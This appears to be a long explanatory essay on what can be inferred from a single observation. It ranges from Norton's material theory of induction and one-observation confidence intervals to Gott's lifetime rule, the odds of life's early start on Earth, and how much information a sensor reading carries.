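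A learner must also work out which earlier bags are relevant. Someone who has learned that solid objects of one kind share a shape should not expect the same of a liquid such as milk. Kemp and colleagues extended the model to sort categories into groups, each with its own pattern of variation. After two examples from each of two solid and two non-solid categories, the model put the solid categories in one group and the non-solid categories in another. It then generalised from a new solid by shape and from a new non-solid by material.

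Someone has to supply the model's top-level prior, in this case a prior over how much bags vary, because the model doesn't learn it from data. Kemp and colleagues accept this and hope the top-level assumptions can be made so simple that nobody would object to them.

### Curie's crystals

Norton (2021) doubts that any general scheme, probabilistic or not, can determine which single cases are enough to support a general rule. His example in *The Material Theory of Induction*, which is close to Mill's chemist, is Marie Curie's work on radium chloride. She processed several tons of uranium ore residue, through thousands of crystallisations, to obtain about a tenth of a gram of it. In her 1903 dissertation, she wrote that crystals of radium chloride look exactly like those of barium chloride. She meant all such crystals, although the only pure ones she had seen would have made a small speck. Ernest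 Rutherford repeated the claim as a general fact ten years later.

The traditional rule for such inferences is "some As are B, therefore all As are B". *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* (Norton, 2022) points out that this rule would also have allowed Curie to conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris, or at room temperature, or in lumps of a tenth of a gram. Nearly every choice of A and B gives a bad inference. Even within crystallography, A and B must be chosen carefully. A chemist who sees one cubic crystal of table salt can infer that all salt crystals belong to the cubic system, a family of shapes with three perpendicular axes of equal length, which includes both cubes and octahedra. She can't infer that all salt crystals are cubes, because salt forms octahedra when it crystallises in the presence of urea.

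Philosophers have tried to repair the rule by restricting it to natural kinds. *The Material Theory of Induction Stated and Illustrated* (Norton, 2014), a draft of the book's first chapter, replies that being a perfect cube is surely as natural a property as any, but is still the wrong one to generalise.

On his view, Curie's inference was good because each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic crystallographic form. Chemists established this during the nineteenth century and called it Haüy's principle, after the French mineralogist René Just Haüy. The principle identifies which property of a single sample a chemist can generalise, and it applies only to crystals. It has exceptions, such as calcium carbonate, which crystallises both as calcite and as aragonite. The substance therefore doesn't always fix the form, as it would in one of Davies and Russell's determinations,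 and Curie took a small risk that radium chloride was another exception.

Norton calls this a *material* theory because the matter of an inference, not its logical form, makes it good or bad. Its answer to Mill is that one sample is enough when some fact ensures that the others are like it, and no such fact connects the colours of crows. For marbles in a bag, the fact might be that the factory fills each bag from a single vat.

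Norton would not accept Kemp and colleagues' model as a general account of learning, though he could accept it wherever facts about the situation supply the probabilities. He argues that probabilities can't express complete ignorance. Suppose a learner has no evidence about which of a thousand colours a marble will be. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so she must give a very small one to nearly every colour. If turquoise is among them, she is almost certain that the marble isn't turquoise, though she knows nothing about it. Some Bayesians respond by representing ignorance with a set of probability distributions, but he thinks this abandons the idea that a probability measures support. His objection has little force against the marble calculation once the learner has seen other bags, but it is more serious for the prior at the top of the model, where she has no earlier bags to go on.

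### How do we know the facts?

An obvious objection to Norton's theory is that it leads to a regress. Haüy's principle is itself a generalisation, so someone must have inferred it from particular crystals, and that inference needed its own facts to justify it, and so on. Norton says in the epilogue to *The Material Theory of Induction* that audiences often raise this objection. His first response is that no rival theory has solved Hume's problem to everyone's satisfaction either.

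Norton also thinks the regress is less harmful in his version. If rules justify inductions, the defender of a rule needs a second rule to justify it, and then a third. He writes in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that even a step or two of this is strained, and that nothing in science resembles it. But tracing the facts behind Curie's inference leads to Haüy's principle and then to much of nineteenth-century physics and chemistry, which scientists actually investigated.

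But the chain of support seems to have to start with particular observations, which can't license any generalisation by themselves. Norton replies that this pictures science as a tower, in which each layer of stones rests only on the one below. He compares it instead to an arch, where stones also hold up those beneath them, and which builders support with scaffolding until the last stones are in place. Scientists, he says, likewise begin with general hypotheses for which they have no support yet, use them to license inferences, and must later find evidence for them. Once they have done so, every claim has support from others, and none has to be assumed provisionally.

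The reply describes scientific practice well, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. False beliefs can support one another too, so mutual support doesn't guarantee truth. Norton could answer that investigators keep testing their sets of beliefs against new observations, and that most false sets eventually fail. That is plausible for a science with a long history, but much less so for someone who has made one observation and can't make another. She may have used a hypothesis to generalise from that observation, but she has no further evidence to test the hypothesis.

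The philosopher Thomas Kelly noticed in 2010 that Norton had described his theory in two ways, saying in one that facts license an inference and in the other that *knowledge* of facts does. The difference is especially important when there is only one case. In the mid-eighteenth century, many people who studied crystals doubted that their forms followed any simple system. A chemist of that time with a speck of radium chloride would have had the same fact to support his inference as Curie had, but no way of knowing it. If facts alone license inferences, he could have generalised as safely as she did. But from his point of view he would have been guessing, with no reason to choose the crystal's form over its size.

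## What can be concluded from one number?

The chemist with a speck of radium chloride didn't know how much one sample might differ from the next. Statisticians face the same problem with even less to go on when they have only a single number. Suppose a traveller reads a thermometer once, at noon, in a town she knows nothing about, and it shows 20°C. She wants to know the town's average noon temperature. With readings from two days, she could use the difference between them to judge how much the temperature varies, and so how far either reading is likely to be from the average. With one reading she has no difference to use, and the textbook formula for estimating variance fails because it divides by the number of observations minus one, which is zero.

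One observation can be enough to calculate a finite range for the average. In *Confidence Intervals From One Observation*, Rodríguez describes the belief that this is impossible as part of the folklore of statistics.

### A guarantee from one reading

A confidence interval is a range that a fixed method computes from the data. A 95% method gives a range that contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever the true value is. The percentage describes how often the method is right over many uses, so it doesn't mean that a particular range has a 95% chance of being right.

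Suppose that readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures their typical distance from the mean, and that nobody knows either. After observing x, report the range from x − c|x| to x + c|x|, where |x| is the distance of x from zero and c is a number chosen in advance. This range misses μ only if x lies more than c times as far from μ as from zero. For a positive μ and a c greater than 1, that means

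−μ/(c − 1) < x < μ/(c + 1)

If c = 9.7 and the true mean is 10, the range misses the mean only when x falls between −1.15 and 0.93. When σ is 1, the readings cluster around 10 and almost never fall in that band. When σ is 100, they scatter so widely that only 0.8% of them land in it. The worst case is σ = 10, where the range misses 5% of the time.

The general result follows in two steps. For large c the band is about 2μ/c wide, and the height of the bell curve at zero is φ(μ/σ)/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. Multiplying the two, and writing ν for μ/σ, gives

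probability of a miss ≈ (2/c) × ν × φ(ν)

The product νφ(ν) is largest at ν = 1, where it equals 0.242. The probability of a miss is therefore at most about 0.484/c, which is 5% when c is about 9.7.

Several people seem to have found this independently. Abbott and Rosenblatt published it in 1962, and Rodríguez heard from the statistician Herbert Robbins that an electrical engineer, Robert Machol, had discovered it. Portnoy and DasGupta (2022), in *Valid confidence intervals for μ,σ when there is only one observation available*, think theorists probably knew of it before 1960. Charles Stein presented it as "an amusing problem" in a 1965 course at Stanford, using the range from −c|x| to c|x|. In 1990 David Edelman published a version for the centre of an unknown distribution with a single peak. Stephen Portnoy, who had taken Stein's course, then looked for the method with the shortest ranges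 for a given guarantee. Portnoy (2019), in *Invariance, Optimality, and a 1-Observation Confidence Interval for a Normal Mean*, found one that gives shorter ranges than both simple forms. Gerard (2026), in *Constructing and extending n=1 Bayesian confidence intervals for location parameters*, reports that the best 95% range for a positive x runs from about −9.15x to 10.15x, which is less than 1% shorter than x ± 9.7|x|.

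The bell curve isn't essential either. Robbins showed that for any symmetric distribution with a single peak, the probability of a miss is at most 1/(1 + c), so c = 19 is enough for 95%. Rodríguez offers readers a bet on this with c = 9. The reader picks any such distribution, with any mean, and shows him one number drawn from it. He wins $1 if his range covers the mean and pays $5 if it doesn't. Since he loses at most one round in ten, he should gain at least 40 cents per round on average.

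### Where is zero?

The traveller's 95% range runs from −174°C to 214°C, which is so wide that she learns almost nothing from it. If the thermometer had been marked in Fahrenheit, it would have shown 68°F, and the same recipe would have given a range from −346°C to 386°C, which starts well below absolute zero. The 95% guarantee holds on both scales, but the ranges differ because zero is a different temperature on each.

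She can measure distances from any value A, not just the zero of either scale, and report x ± c|x − A|. If she had guessed 15°C before looking, her range would have been −28.5°C to 68.5°C. But she has to choose A before she sees the reading. Someone who set A to 20 after seeing a reading of 20 would get a range of zero width, with no guarantee. Rodríguez points out that setting A to one's best prior guess at the mean gives the shortest ranges, and remarks that this looks like Bayesianism entering a classical method. The observation can never rule out that guess, because, as *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023) notes, ranges of this kind always contain A.

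Gerard tried the method on 'Oumuamua, discovered in 2017, the first interstellar object astronomers had seen pass through the Solar System. Its speed far from the Sun was 26.4 km/s. Eight months before the discovery, another team had predicted that such objects would average about 25 km/s. With A set to 25, the single object gives a 95% range of 12.2 to 39.2 km/s for the average speed of interstellar visitors. With A set to zero, the range would have been about −242 to 268 km/s.

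The precision therefore came almost entirely from the prediction, and it deserves some suspicion. The method misses only when an observation lands much closer to A than to the true mean. Here the observation, 26.4, is very close to A, 25, so a miss would also produce a short range like this one. The next two interstellar visitors had speeds of 32.3 and 58.0 km/s. With all three, Gerard's extension of the method gives a range of 6.6 to 64.3 km/s, which is wider than the range from 'Oumuamua alone.

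He also worked out which prior would lead a Bayesian to almost the same range. This prior treats each factor of ten in the distance between A and the true mean as equally probable, and it assumes that σ exactly equals that distance, which is the worst case above. A single observation can't correct the second assumption because, in Gerard's analysis, it doesn't change the learner's opinion about the ratio of that distance to σ. Portnoy and DasGupta regard the results for a single number as mainly a curiosity, which seems right.

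### How long will it last?

A better-known rule about durations relies on a similar unstated prior. In 1969 J. Richard Gott, an American astrophysicist, visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the moment of his visit, so it was equally likely to fall anywhere in the Wall's lifetime. He published the argument in *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects* (1993).

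Let r be the fraction of the lifetime that has already passed. If r is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, it has a 95% probability of lying between 0.025 and 0.975. The ratio of future to past is (1 − r)/r, which is 39 at the lower limit and 1/39 at the upper. So, with 95% confidence, the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. With 50% confidence, it will last between a third and three times as long. For the Wall, the 50% range was two years and eight months to 24 years. The Wall fell in 1989, 20 years after Gott's visit.

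A Bayesian can reproduce Gott's rule only with a particular prior, although the rule seems to need none. If the total lifetime is T, a visitor who arrives at a random moment is equally likely to find any age up to T, so the likelihood of finding age t is 1/T for every T greater than t. Suppose the prior probability of T is also proportional to 1/T. The posterior is then proportional to 1/T², and the probability that the total exceeds y times the present age is 1/y. The future will be more than 39 times the past if the total exceeds 40 times the present age, so the chance of this is 1/40, the same as under Gott's rule.

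Under this prior, a lifetime of one to ten years is as probable as one of ten to a hundred years, or of a million to ten million. That may be reasonable for a wall in a strange city, but it gives a woman of 90 an even chance of reaching 180. The physicist Carlton Caves, a critic of the rule, offered to bet Gott that each of several elderly dogs would die before doubling its age. The visitor must also arrive at a random time, so a wedding guest should not conclude, an hour after the ceremony, that the marriage will probably be over within 39 hours.

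Gott applied the same reasoning to humanity, using a person's place in the order of births. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) explain the calculation in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. If N people ever live, the chance of being any particular one of them is 1/N, which favours small values of N. They put the birth rank of someone alive today at about 50 billion. Under a prior that treats each factor of ten in N as equally probable, there is a 95% chance that fewer than a trillion people will ever live. Critics of the 1/N factor, such as the statistician Radford Neal, object that it would give some people very strange beliefs. For instance, the last survivor of a catastrophe would have some reason to think that few people had ever lived.

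Brewer and colleagues accept this consequence, and argue that any method of inference will mislead people with unusual evidence. Someone born in Monaco, for example, might never have learned the population of any country. If she starts with no opinion about how the world's people are divided among countries, her birthplace should make her 75% sure that Monaco has more people than the United States. She has calculated correctly but reached a false conclusion. Few people will make this mistake, because few people are born in Monaco.

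### Predictions from everyday experience

People who meet a woman of 90 don't expect her to reach 180, so they must be using some prior other than Gott's. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), the cognitive scientists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum tested what it might be by asking about 350 students to predict a total from one value. They asked how much a film would take altogether if it had taken $10 million so far, how long a man of 39 would live, and how long a cake would bake if it had already been in the oven for 35 minutes. Each student saw at most one value for each kind of quantity, but different students saw different values, so the researchers could plot how the median prediction changed with the value given.

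They compared these medians with the predictions of Bayes' rule. They used 1/T as the likelihood, as in Gott's rule, and the real distribution of each quantity as the prior, taken from records of films, poems, lifespans and so on. The best prediction was the total that was equally likely to be too high or too low.

How to make that prediction depends on the shape of the distribution:

| Shape of the distribution | Examples | Best prediction from a value t |
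|---|---|---|
| Roughly a bell curve | Lifespans, running times of films | Near the average while t is small, then a little more than t |
| Power law, with probability proportional to T^(−γ) | Film takings, lengths of poems | t multiplied by 2^(1/γ) |
| Erlang, with probability proportional to T × e^(−T/β) | Terms in the US House of Representatives, reigns of pharaohs | t plus 0.69β |

When γ is 1, the power-law prediction is 2t, which is also the middle of Gott's range. A film that has already earned a lot is probably a hit and will earn a lot more. In the Erlang case, multiplying the prior by 1/T leaves e^(−T/β), so the expected remaining time is the same however much time has passed. A representative who has served fifteen years is expected to serve as many more years as one who has served three.

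For most of the quantities, the students' median predictions followed the appropriate pattern closely. Students multiplied when the question was about film takings, and added a constant when it was about a politician's time in office. They even did well with cakes, whose baking times have an irregular distribution that no simple formula describes. Their predictions for pharaohs' reigns had the right form but were too long, apparently because they overestimated how long pharaohs usually reigned.

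These are medians, however, and the median of a group's answers can reflect more knowledge than any one member has. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, showed that a group could have produced similar medians even if each person remembered only a couple of examples. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the students know as a group than of how any one of them thinks.

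In either case, the students needed only one number because they had already heard of many films and many deaths. From these they had learned how much such quantities vary, just as a person learns from earlier bags how much marbles vary. When they predicted a young man's lifespan, the number they were given hardly affected their answer.

### The one known case of life

We know of only one inhabited planet, so we can't compare several to learn how long life usually takes to begin. Earth had oceans by about 4.4 billion years ago and life by at least 3.7 billion years ago. Life may continue here for another billion years or so. Its early start may seem to show that life begins easily wherever conditions are right.

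A *selection effect* makes this inference harder. It occurs when the way an observation comes about prevents the observer from getting some of the possible results. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) gives a simple example involving abiogenesis, the origin of life from lifeless matter. Suppose that evolution always takes 3.7 billion years to get from the first cells to geologists, and that the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable 0.9 billion years from now. Then life had to start at least 2.8 billion years ago for anyone ever to ask when it started. Every geologist in the universe would therefore find an early start, even if life hardly ever began.

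Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, built this effect into the likelihood. In their model, life has a constant probability λ of starting per billion years once a planet is ready for it. Let a be the time by which life had appeared on the Earth, and b the latest time at which it could have appeared and still led to us by now, both counted from when the Earth became ready. Since we could only have found ourselves on a planet where life began before b, the likelihood is the chance of a start before a, *given* a start before b:

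(1 − e^(−λa)) / (1 − e^(−λb))

If λ is very large, the likelihood is close to 1, because life starts almost at once. If λ is very small, a start is about equally likely at any moment before b, so the likelihood is close to a/b. It never falls below a/b, so the early start can count against extremely rare life by a factor of at most b/a.

The size of that factor depends on dates that geologists still dispute. In a scenario that Spiegel and Turner call optimistic, a is 0.2 billion years and b is 3 billion, which gives a factor of 15, or about four bits of evidence. In their conservative scenarios, life appeared shortly before it would have been too late, and the factor is 1.1, which is practically no evidence. A hypothetical start within ten million years would give a factor of 300, but they stress that nobody has direct evidence for such an early start.

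The conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. Spiegel and Turner compared the results from three priors that could each be seen as expressing ignorance. The table shows the probability that life takes, on average, more than a billion years to start, using their optimistic scenario and limiting λ to at most 1,000 per billion years.

| What the prior treats as equally probable | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
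|---|---|---|
| Every value of λ | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Every factor of ten in λ, from 0.001 upwards | 50% | About 12% |
| Every average waiting time, up to 1,000 billion years | 99.9% | Over 99% |

Only someone with the middle prior learns much, and she would learn less if she allowed for smaller values of λ. Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis had earlier found strong evidence that life is common. Brewer and colleagues attribute most of that result to a prior that inadvertently favoured high rates.

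A prior question is whether the existence of life on the Earth is evidence that life starts easily. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that it isn't, because we were bound to find ourselves on a planet where life had begun. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes Daniel Whitmire's reply that we should reason as if we didn't yet know whether life would begin here. He argues that the Earth was then an ordinary lifeless planet, and so a fair sample of planets like it. But a fair sample has to be chosen without regard to the outcome, and we chose the Earth because we live here.

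Brewer and colleagues largely side with Carter. They calculate that our existence rules out only rates so low that observers would probably have appeared nowhere. If the universe held a million suitable planets, the chance of observers arising on any one of them would have to be more than roughly one in a million. They contrast this with Neal's method, which does not treat the observer as a random draw from everyone who exists. Under a prior spread evenly over many factors of ten, his method would make a person 99.9% sure, from her existence alone, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. They find it absurd that someone could learn this much about other planets while confined to a prison cell.

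### Can the odds avoid the prior?

In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, tried to reduce the influence of the prior by comparing only two hypotheses. Either life usually starts within a small part of a planet's habitable lifetime, or it usually takes much longer than that lifetime. He treated the speed of evolution from first life to intelligence as unknown, and calculated the odds of a fast start using the speed least favourable to it. He found odds of at least 3 to 1 for a fast start, but only 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare.

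For the Earth's dates, his formula for the minimum odds is

T / (2t)

where T is the time for which the Earth can support life, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the time by which life had appeared. The selection effect accounts for the 2. If life and intelligence are both improbable, and both happened anyway before time ran out, then life must have started early enough to leave room for intelligence. This makes a start within the first t years about twice as probable as it would otherwise be, or 2t/T instead of t/T. On the fast hypothesis the probability is close to 1, and dividing one by the other gives the odds.

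| Earliest evidence of life | Billions of years ago | t, in billions of years | Minimum odds for a fast start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossils in Greenland | 3.7 | 0.70 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon isotopes in a zircon crystal | 4.1 | 0.30 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Date of the last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 0.20 | 13 to 1 |

The last row was new in 2025. The last universal common ancestor, or LUCA, is the ancestor that all known living things share. In 2024 a team of biologists estimated its age from the differences between genes that had duplicated before it lived, using fossils and isotopes to calibrate the rate of change. The new date took Kipping's odds past 10 to 1, a conventional threshold for "strong" evidence. He found that the odds stayed at 10 to 1 or higher if the Earth remained habitable for longer or shorter than expected, and even if an unknown civilisation had arisen more than 500 million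 years ago.

Kipping himself notes that the date may not hold up. The biologists' 95% range for it runs from 4.09 to 4.33 billion years ago, and his formula gives odds of about 8 to 1 and 36 to 1 for those two dates. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) points out that the estimate is also puzzling because the LUCA it describes was already much like a modern microbe, had defences of the kind that bacteria use against viruses, and lived among other organisms. If that description is right, life must have begun well before LUCA, which would raise Kipping's odds further. But someone who finds so much evolution in 200 million years hard to believe could reasonably doubt the date instead.

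The minimum also holds only within his model, in which intelligence has a constant chance of appearing once life exists. If intelligence instead always takes 4.2 billion years to evolve, as it seems to have done here, then with 0.9 billion years left, life could have started no later than 3.3 billion years ago. That leaves a window of 1.1 billion years. On the slow hypothesis, the chance of a start in the first 0.2 billion years of that window is nearly one in five, so the odds for a fast start fall to about 5 to 1.

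Comparing two hypotheses doesn't remove the prior altogether either. Odds of 13 to 1 assume that fast and slow were equally probable before the evidence. A chemist whose knowledge of molecules led her to think a slow start was a thousand times more probable would still favour it by 77 to 1 after hearing about LUCA. The evidence shifts the odds by 3.7 bits, while her prior favoured a slow start by about ten bits, which could be reasonable.

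Later papers have remained cautious without directly disputing the new figure. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) says that the early date may reflect selection rather than a high rate, and that analyses like Kipping's have narrowed the uncertainty but not removed it. Brewer and colleagues reworked a simplified form of Kipping's 2020 model. They showed that rival likelihoods in this literature agree once it is clear which facts belong to the prior and which to the data, and they concluded that life could still be very rare despite its early start. Kipping's result is compatible with that, because at odds of 13 to 1, someone who began undecided would still give a slow start a probability of about 7%. He also limits his claim to planets like the early Earth, which may themselves be rare.

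Chen and Kipping (2018) calculated in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective* that evidence of an earlier start to life on Earth could only put a lower limit on the rate at which life begins, whereas a survey of other planets could measure it. Spiegel and Turner thought that one more example of life, if it had arisen independently of ours, would be much stronger evidence than anything in the Earth's own record. Suppose biologists found such an organism on Mars, and Mars had been habitable for a billion years. If λ were 0.001 per billion years, the chance of life starting there would have been one in a thousand, so the discovery would count against that rate by about ten bits. No selection effect would weaken this evidence, because we would be here to look at Mars whether or not anything had ever lived there.

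## How much information about the world does a sensor reading carry?

A photograph holds far more data than the traveller's one thermometer reading, but the amount of data doesn't determine how much it reveals about the world. A colour picture 512 pixels wide and 512 high has three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), and computers usually store each number as eight binary digits, which makes 512 × 512 × 3 × 8 = 6,291,456 digits. A picture of the same size taken with the lens cap on has just as many digits but reveals almost nothing about the room. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, made this point in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky and added that a much better camera would hardly help.

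### Entropy and mutual information

Stone (2018), in *Information Theory*, compares a binary digit to a pint bottle, which can hold anything from nothing to a full pint. A binary digit likewise conveys between zero and one bit on average, depending on how predictable it is. Learning that something with probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits. If a bent coin lands heads 90% of the time, a head gives only 0.15 bits and a tail gives 3.32. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is

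0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits

This average is the *entropy* of the toss. For any quantity X, the entropy H(X) is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all its possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, the most that anything with two outcomes can have.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a reading is, which is not the same as how much it reveals about the world. *Mutual information* measures the second thing. It is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and for a reading Y and a state of the world X it is

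I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The last term is the entropy that remains in the reading once the state is known. It measures how much of the reading's unpredictability comes from noise.

Suppose that a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and that a sensor reports its state correctly 90% of the time. The sensor reports "on" half the time, so its reading has an entropy of one bit. Someone who knew the lamp's state could predict the reading with 90% accuracy, so for them its entropy would be only 0.47 bits. The reading therefore provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the lamp, which is called the mutual information. If a fault made the sensor report "on" or "off" at random, its reading would still have an entropy of one bit, but the mutual information would be zero.

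A photo taken with the lens cap on shows nothing of the scene, but its compressed file can still be large. If every pixel were exactly black, the photo would compress to almost nothing, but real sensors add random electronic noise, which hardly compresses at all. The size of a compressed file is therefore only an upper limit on how much the picture can reveal about the world.

How much a picture reveals also depends on the question. In *Information-driven design of imaging systems*, Pinkard, Kabuli and colleagues (2024) developed a way to estimate how much information a camera's pictures contain about the objects in front of it. One test was to recognise which of ten kinds of object a lensless camera had recorded, which takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The recordings contained about a hundred times as much information as the task needed, but much of that information was evidently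 about other features of the objects. The total did not predict which camera design would give the best recognition.

### The one-bit limit

Yudkowsky claims in *That Alien Message* that one more binary digit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To check this, suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of p predict that the next digit will be 1, and the others predict 0. The digit is 1 with probability p, which eliminates 1 − p of the probability, and 0 with probability 1 − p, which eliminates p. The expected amount eliminated is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is never more than a half. A binary digit also yields at most one bit of information on average, because its entropy can't exceed one bit.

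A particular digit can yield much more. Imagine a perfectly reliable fire alarm that sounds on one night in 1,024. When it sounds, the owner of the building gains log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. When it stays silent, he gains log₂(1,024/1,023), or about 0.0014 bits. Before he knows which it will be, the expected yield is

(1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits

The one-bit limit seldom constrains a reasoner. Under that limit, the 512 × 512 picture could carry over 200,000 times the 27 bits needed to single out one theory among a hundred million. Whether the digits are related to the question matters much more. Yudkowsky's remark that an uncorrelated digit provides no information is true only in a loose sense of "correlation". Suppose that a town's temperatures are spread symmetrically around 15°C, and that a digit records whether today's temperature is within five degrees of 15. The digit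 has zero statistical correlation with the temperature because it doesn't distinguish hot days from cold ones, but it still rules out many temperatures. A digit is useless only when its *mutual information* with the quantity in question is zero, and that depends partly on the learner's prior.

### What the sensor discards

Suppose that a camera turns a scene X into a picture Y, and that software then turns Y into an improved picture Z without any further access to the scene. The *data processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, states that

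I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Software that enhances a picture can't add information about the scene, however clever it is. Anyone with the original can run the software herself, so she learns nothing more from the enhanced version. Someone with only the enhanced version can't learn more than someone with both. A superintelligence can find patterns in a picture that people miss, but it can't recover information that was never recorded in the file.

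Software computes much of an ordinary colour photograph. As Pinkard and colleagues explain, most digital cameras have a red, green or blue filter over each pixel, so each pixel measures only one of the three colours, and a program estimates the other two from nearby pixels. If the 512 × 512 picture came straight from a sensor of that size, the camera measured only a third of the picture's numbers and computed the rest from them.

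Engineers often clean up pictures before a program has to recognise what is in them, and the program then does better, which seems to conflict with the inequality. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) explain why such processing can help, using a program that sorts examples into two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points around its own average. The program estimates the two averages from labelled examples, then assigns each new example to the nearer one. With few labelled examples, its estimates are poor, and the errors add up over all the measurements. Turgeman and Tirer prove that replacing the measurements with a smaller number of suitable combinations, which keep the two averages just as far apart, lowers the expected error rate for any finite number of labelled examples.

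If the averages of two classes are four standard deviations apart, and a program has ten labelled examples of each class with 1,000 measurements per example, their formula gives an error rate of about 30% on new cases. The rate falls to about 10% if the program first reduces the 1,000 measurements to 100 combinations. An ideal classifier that already knew the averages would get 2.3% wrong either way, so the processing helps the program use information that was already in the measurements. To find good combinations, however, the program needs many other examples, though these don't have to be labelled.

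### Two red peppers

Cameras also lose most of the detail in the colour of light. Light is a mixture of wavelengths, and its *spectrum* is the amount of each. *Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction* (Fu, Souza and colleagues, 2024) examines collections of spectral images that divide the visible range into 31 narrow bands. An ordinary camera has red, green and blue channels, and each channel adds up the light from all the bands, weighted by its sensitivity to each band. Three sums can't determine 31 unknown amounts, so many different spectra give the same three numbers.

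Human eyes have the same limitation, since they have three kinds of colour receptor. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* gives the example of pure 580-nanometre light, which looks yellow. A suitable mixture of 560- and 620-nanometre light looks exactly the same, and no later stage of vision can tell the two apart. *Differentiating Biological Colours with Few and Many Sensors* reports an experiment in which every set of three camera values fitted a range of spectra, which was widest for colours near mid-grey. A hyperspectral camera, which measures many narrow bands separately, gave a single spectrum for each pixel.

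Fu and colleagues give the example of a photograph of two red peppers, one real and one fake. At the points they compared, the red, green and blue values were (86, 21, 10) for one pepper and (86, 21, 8) for the other, although the true spectra differed substantially at the red end. A neural network trained to reconstruct spectra from photographs predicted almost the same spectrum for both peppers, and both predictions were wrong.

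Such networks had scored very well in competitions. Fu and colleagues point out that the test images contained few lookalikes, and suggest that the networks may infer the spectrum partly from what the scene appears to show. This often works because lookalikes are fairly rare in everyday scenes. But it relies on prior knowledge of what peppers are usually like, which doesn't help detect a fake one.

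Noise can hide a difference even when the sensor responds to it. Pinkard and colleagues consider a point of light that is equally likely to be one source or two fainter sources close together, so the correct answer carries exactly one bit of information. A noiseless picture could in principle distinguish the two cases however close the sources were, but a noisy picture provides less than one bit, and even the best possible guesser is sometimes wrong. A blurred picture with little noise can provide more information than a sharp picture with a lot of noise.

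Rounding and compression lose information too. A camera with 256 levels of brightness assigns the same number to two surfaces that fall within the same level. Lossy compression, such as JPEG, saves space by discarding fine detail that people seldom notice but a physicist might need. Saving the file again at a higher quality doesn't restore the lost detail.

### Measuring the same thing again

Averaging repeated readings reduces noise slowly. If the errors are independent, averaging n readings divides the typical error by √n. Halving the error adds one bit, so each additional bit requires four times as many readings. Once the first reading has narrowed the possibilities considerably, n readings provide about ½ log₂ n more bits than one reading does.

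For an exact figure, suppose that a learner's prior for some fixed temperature is a bell curve with standard deviation s, and that each reading has independent, bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ. Then n readings provide

½ log₂(1 + n s²/σ²) bits

With s = 10°C and σ = 1°C, the results are as follows:

| Number of readings | Information about the temperature | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) |
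|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 bits | 1°C |
| 4 | 4.3 bits | 0.5°C |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.1°C |
| 10,000 | 10.0 bits | 0.01°C |
| 1,000,000 | 13.3 bits | 0.001°C |

A million readings of a fixed quantity provide only ten bits more information about it than a single reading does. titotal doubts that the 2,001st frame of a falling apple could add much to the 2,000 before it. If each frame were just another reading of the same fixed quantity, the 2,001st would add about 0.0004 bits.

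Even these figures are too high if the errors aren't independent. Suppose the thermometer also has a constant error, and the learner knows only that it is typically about half a degree in either direction. Averaging can't remove this error, because it is the same in every reading. A million readings then provide 4.3 bits, no more than four readings would provide from a thermometer without the constant error.

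A different kind of measurement can add far more information. Suppose an inspector wants to tell the fake pepper from the real one, and knows that their blue values average 8 and 10 respectively. If noise typically shifts the value by 4, one photograph of a pepper lets her classify it correctly only 60% of the time and provides about 0.04 bits. Now suppose the two peppers differ by eight times the typical noise in one narrow band at the red end of the spectrum. A single reading in that band provides almost the full bit, and she will make about one mistake in 30,000. She would need 256 photographs with independent noise to do as well with the ordinary camera. If the two peppers had the same average values in all three colours, no number of photographs would be enough.

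### Knowing the instrument

The inspector's success depended on prior knowledge. She needed to know what real and fake peppers look like in that band, how noisy the instrument was, and what lamp was shining on the peppers, since the light that reaches a camera depends on the lamp as well as the surface. Most of this knowledge comes from earlier measurements.

The same is true of units and timing. A reading of 20 means little to someone who doesn't know whether the scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit. Someone who calculates an acceleration from three positions, but believes the time between them was twice its actual length, will get a quarter of the true figure.

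Someone who doesn't know how an instrument behaves may mistake its quirks for facts about the world. Pinkard and colleagues warn that optical flaws, vibration and flickering light all make pictures vary, which can inflate an estimate of how much the pictures reveal about the objects. They suspect this happened in their tests with a microscope lit by a single small lamp. Its pictures of white blood cells seemed to contain more information than would be expected from how well they predicted the cells' protein levels. Calibration images, which record how the instrument behaves, can help separate variation caused by the instrument from variation in the objects.

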